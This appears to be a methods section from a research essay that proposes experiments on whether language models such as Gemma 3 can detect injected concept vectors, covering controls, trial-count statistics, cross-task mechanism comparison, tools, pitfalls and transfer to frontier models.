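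**Random directions.** Most studies give random vectors the same length as the concept vectors. Ferrara points out that this equalizes the size of the disturbance but not the damage it does. He instead tries to match random directions by how much they disrupt the model, though this worked for only one of the eight models. In Gemma, an experimenter could strengthen each random vector until it changed the next-word probabilities on an unrelated text as much as the concept vector did. If the model still reported the concept vectors far more often, general damage would not explain the difference. Testing random vectors in all three places with the MLP intact adds 15,000 answers.

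If Gemma reports nothing when the vector is only at earlier tokens, this could be because no usable signal reaches the answering column or because the signal is too weak to overcome the default "no". Repeating the condition with the trained bias vector, which greatly raises detection under the usual injection, would serve as a positive control and help distinguish these explanations. Ferrara used a model trained on the task as a similar control. It classified all 100 interventions and all 100 shams correctly, so the untrained models' failure was not due to an insensitive test.

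The logits are also worth recording. In Ferrara's study, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every usable trial, but its stated confidence was lower after an intervention. Confidence alone distinguished a randomly chosen intervention from a randomly chosen sham 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How many trials it takes

If every trial were independent, the standard formula for comparing two rates would give the number needed per condition:

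n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and a 90% chance of finding a real difference. With p₁ = 0.39 and p₂ = 0.24,

n = 10.5 × (0.238 + 0.182) / 0.0225 ≈ 196

But trials with the same concept are far from independent. Gemma reports "trees" almost every time and "monuments" never, so a hundred trials with "monuments" say little more than ten. The relevant quantity is ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between concepts. The gap between the success and failure groups (66.1% against 8.8%) already puts ρ at about 0.35, before counting differences within each group. With m trials per concept, N trials are worth

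N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 500 concepts, 10 trials each are worth about 1,200 and 100 trials each about 1,400. Ten times the computing therefore adds less than a fifth to the evidence. Finding the drop from 39% to 24% takes only about 83 concepts with 10 trials each per condition.

Pairing makes the test more precise, because each concept serves as its own control. The standard error of the average drop is

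√[(σ² + 0.42/m) / C]

for C concepts, where σ is the standard deviation of the true drop across concepts and 0.42 is the sum of the two variances above, which errs on the cautious side. If σ is 30 percentage points (a guess that a pilot study should check), 500 concepts with 10 trials each give a standard error of 1.6 points. A 15-point drop is then more than nine standard errors from zero.

Using all 500 concepts helps with the harder question of whether the drop is equally large in two places. The standard error of the difference between two drops is about 2.3 points, so the experiment has a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 points. This is enough to distinguish a full-sized effect of layer 45 from one half as large.

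Detecting a difference takes more trials if few reports survive when the vector is only at earlier tokens. A drop from 10% to 6% is about the same in proportion, but detecting it takes around 960 independent trials per condition instead of 196. Researchers should run a small pilot to estimate the rate before choosing the number of trials. It also helps to decide beforehand how small an effect counts as none. Ferrara did this with an equivalence test, which put an upper limit on the size of any difference the experiment had failed to detect.

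### Reading the result

If reports stop when the vector is only at earlier tokens but persist when it is only at the token position where Gemma answers, Gemma's usual reports depend on a computation at that position. If reports persist in both cases and the layer 45 reset lowers them by a similar proportion, attention probably carries the trace to the same MLP that handles a vector already at the answering position. If reports persist with the vector only at earlier tokens but don't depend on layer 45, that would suggest a second route and favor the hypothesis that several circuits are involved.

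None of these outcomes shows whether the network compares the activations with an expectation. To find out, the experimenter would have to run the context test and record the gate features in both texts.

### Testing whether two tasks share a mechanism

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, provide a design for comparing tasks. They trained Qwen3 models to choose products for fictitious characters with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about noise and price in a washing machine. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights behind these choices, a task their training had not covered.

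A partly trained 32-billion-parameter model chose well but described its preferences poorly (the correlation between its stated weights and those implied by its choices was 0.25). After more training, its choices were only somewhat better, but the correlation rose to 0.83. These two versions were the starting points for 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, and both chose well, but only one described its preferences accurately.

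They then estimated how much each trained component mattered for choosing and how much it mattered for describing, which gives two long lists of numbers, a and b, for each model. The similarity of the lists is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, the components that mattered most for both tasks were in layer 38. In the others, the most important components were in layer 49 for choosing and layer 38 for describing. The researchers also patched components across tasks to check that the scores reflected real effects.

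The same calculation could compare two kinds of self-report, such as detecting an injected thought and disowning a prefilled word. High similarity alone would prove little, because any two tasks answered "yes" or "no" share components for reading the question and producing the answer. The baseline should be the similarity between the injection question and an ordinary yes-or-no question of the same form. Cross-task patching would then test the overlap directly. If resetting the gate features also changed Gemma's judgments about prefilled words, that would weaken the case for separate circuits.

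The OLMo versions from before and after DPO are a natural pair for this. They are less closely matched than Atkinson and colleagues' pairs, because DPO changed much else about the model. Those pairs have a milder form of the same problem, because the accurate models were built on a version with more training.

### Tools and computing

Most of what these experiments need is public:

- Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind, supplies the transcoders and sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3 that Macar and colleagues used. Their code, concept list and prompts are public, as is their version of Gemma with the tendency to refuse removed.
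- The OLMo checkpoints cover each stage of training.
- Zou and colleagues released their code and data splits. Ferrara released a library that adds interventions, sham runs and questions to existing benchmarks.
- *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs for models that have transcoders, displays them, and sets features to chosen values to test the graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced its release, along with a website for exploring the graphs.

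A university group could obtain the hardware for these experiments. Zou and colleagues ran all of theirs on one machine with eight 48-gigabyte A40 graphics cards. Their largest model had 12 billion parameters, but Gemma 3 27B would also fit. At two bytes per number, its weights take about 54 gigabytes and the transcoders for layers 38 to 61 take about 135, out of 384 available. Steering attribution needs fairly little compute. Each step in injection strength takes about as much as four ordinary passes through the model, regardless of the number of features.

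### Pitfalls

**Transcoder error.** Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons in the original MLP. In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, these copies make up 37% of the features and 83% of all feature activations. In the smaller models where they tested this, the remaining features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's computation poorly.

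This suggests a quick check of whether the directions L45 F9959 reads and writes closely match those of one neuron. If they do, the experimenter can repeat the reset on that neuron without the transcoder. If they don't, a second transcoder trained from a different random start would show whether the feature reappears. Graphs can also use neurons directly, like the one Shabalin and Piotrowski built in Gemma 3 27B, which runs from a steering vector to neurons related to distress and apology.

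Because components can compensate for each other, it helps to reset them in groups or to hold the later ones at their previous values. Each group needs a randomly chosen control group of the same size, since resetting enough of any network will change its answers.

A patched run combines activations that would never naturally occur together. This is a problem throughout interpretability, but it is especially serious here because a model that detects disturbances might respond to the patch itself rather than to the information it carries. A useful control is to patch in activations from a different clean run, scaled to cause an equally large change. If these also make the model report an injection, the original result is much weaker evidence that the model was responding to that information.

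The judge in Macar and colleagues' study counts incoherent answers as non-detections, so an intervention that only garbles the text would appear to remove detection. Experiments should therefore score coherence separately. Reading the answer from the first token avoids the judge, but Gemma often begins with an exclamation, and a strict "Yes/No" format suppresses its reports. A practical compromise is to keep the free-form answers, hide the condition from the judge, and have people grade a sample from every condition.

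### From an open model to a frontier model

A circuit in Gemma shows that ordinary training can produce such a mechanism in a transformer, but not that Claude has the same one. Zou and colleagues found similar groups of heads in three model families, which makes it more likely that other models have them too, but the models they studied had at most 12 billion parameters and were tested on a single task. Gemma and Claude also behave differently. The concepts Gemma 3 27B reports most often tend to be concrete and vivid, such as garlic and thunderstorms, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns.

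Negative results from small models don't reliably transfer to larger ones either. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* attributes small models' yes-or-no reports to a general push toward "yes", but allows that this may not happen in models with enough capacity. Ferrara tested eight models with at most 15 billion parameters each and leaves the question open for larger ones.

Outside researchers can't inject vectors into Claude. They can give it the prompts that tell a model it is obsessed with a concept, which would show whether text alone makes it report an injection. Anthropic could go further and trace the circuit itself, as its researchers have already built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But several predictions require only injections and a record of the answers, which is much less work:

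- If Claude's reports depend on a vector in the answering column, they should largely disappear when the experimenter removes it just before the answer.
- If the mechanism compares activations with the context, setting a concept to a fixed level should produce fewer reports in a text about that concept than in an unrelated one.
- If many carriers feed a common gate, two weak injections of unrelated concepts should together produce a report where neither does alone.

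The last prediction is the most specific to the circuit in Gemma. In the toy circuit of carriers and gates, extended to many directions, one concept at strength 2 lowers the gate from 10 to 6, still above the threshold of 5, so the answer is "no". Two unrelated concepts, each at strength 2, lower it to 2, well below the threshold, so the answer is "yes". A single concept with the same overall length as the pair, about 2.8, lowers it only to 4.3, barely enough for a "yes".

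If each concept had its own detector with its own threshold, the model would not report the pair. If only the length of the disturbance mattered, it would report the pair as often as the longer single vector. The test should start with Gemma, because the gate features can be recorded at the same time. Failure in Gemma would be evidence against the account of the circuit, while success in Gemma and failure in Claude would suggest that the two models detect injections differently.
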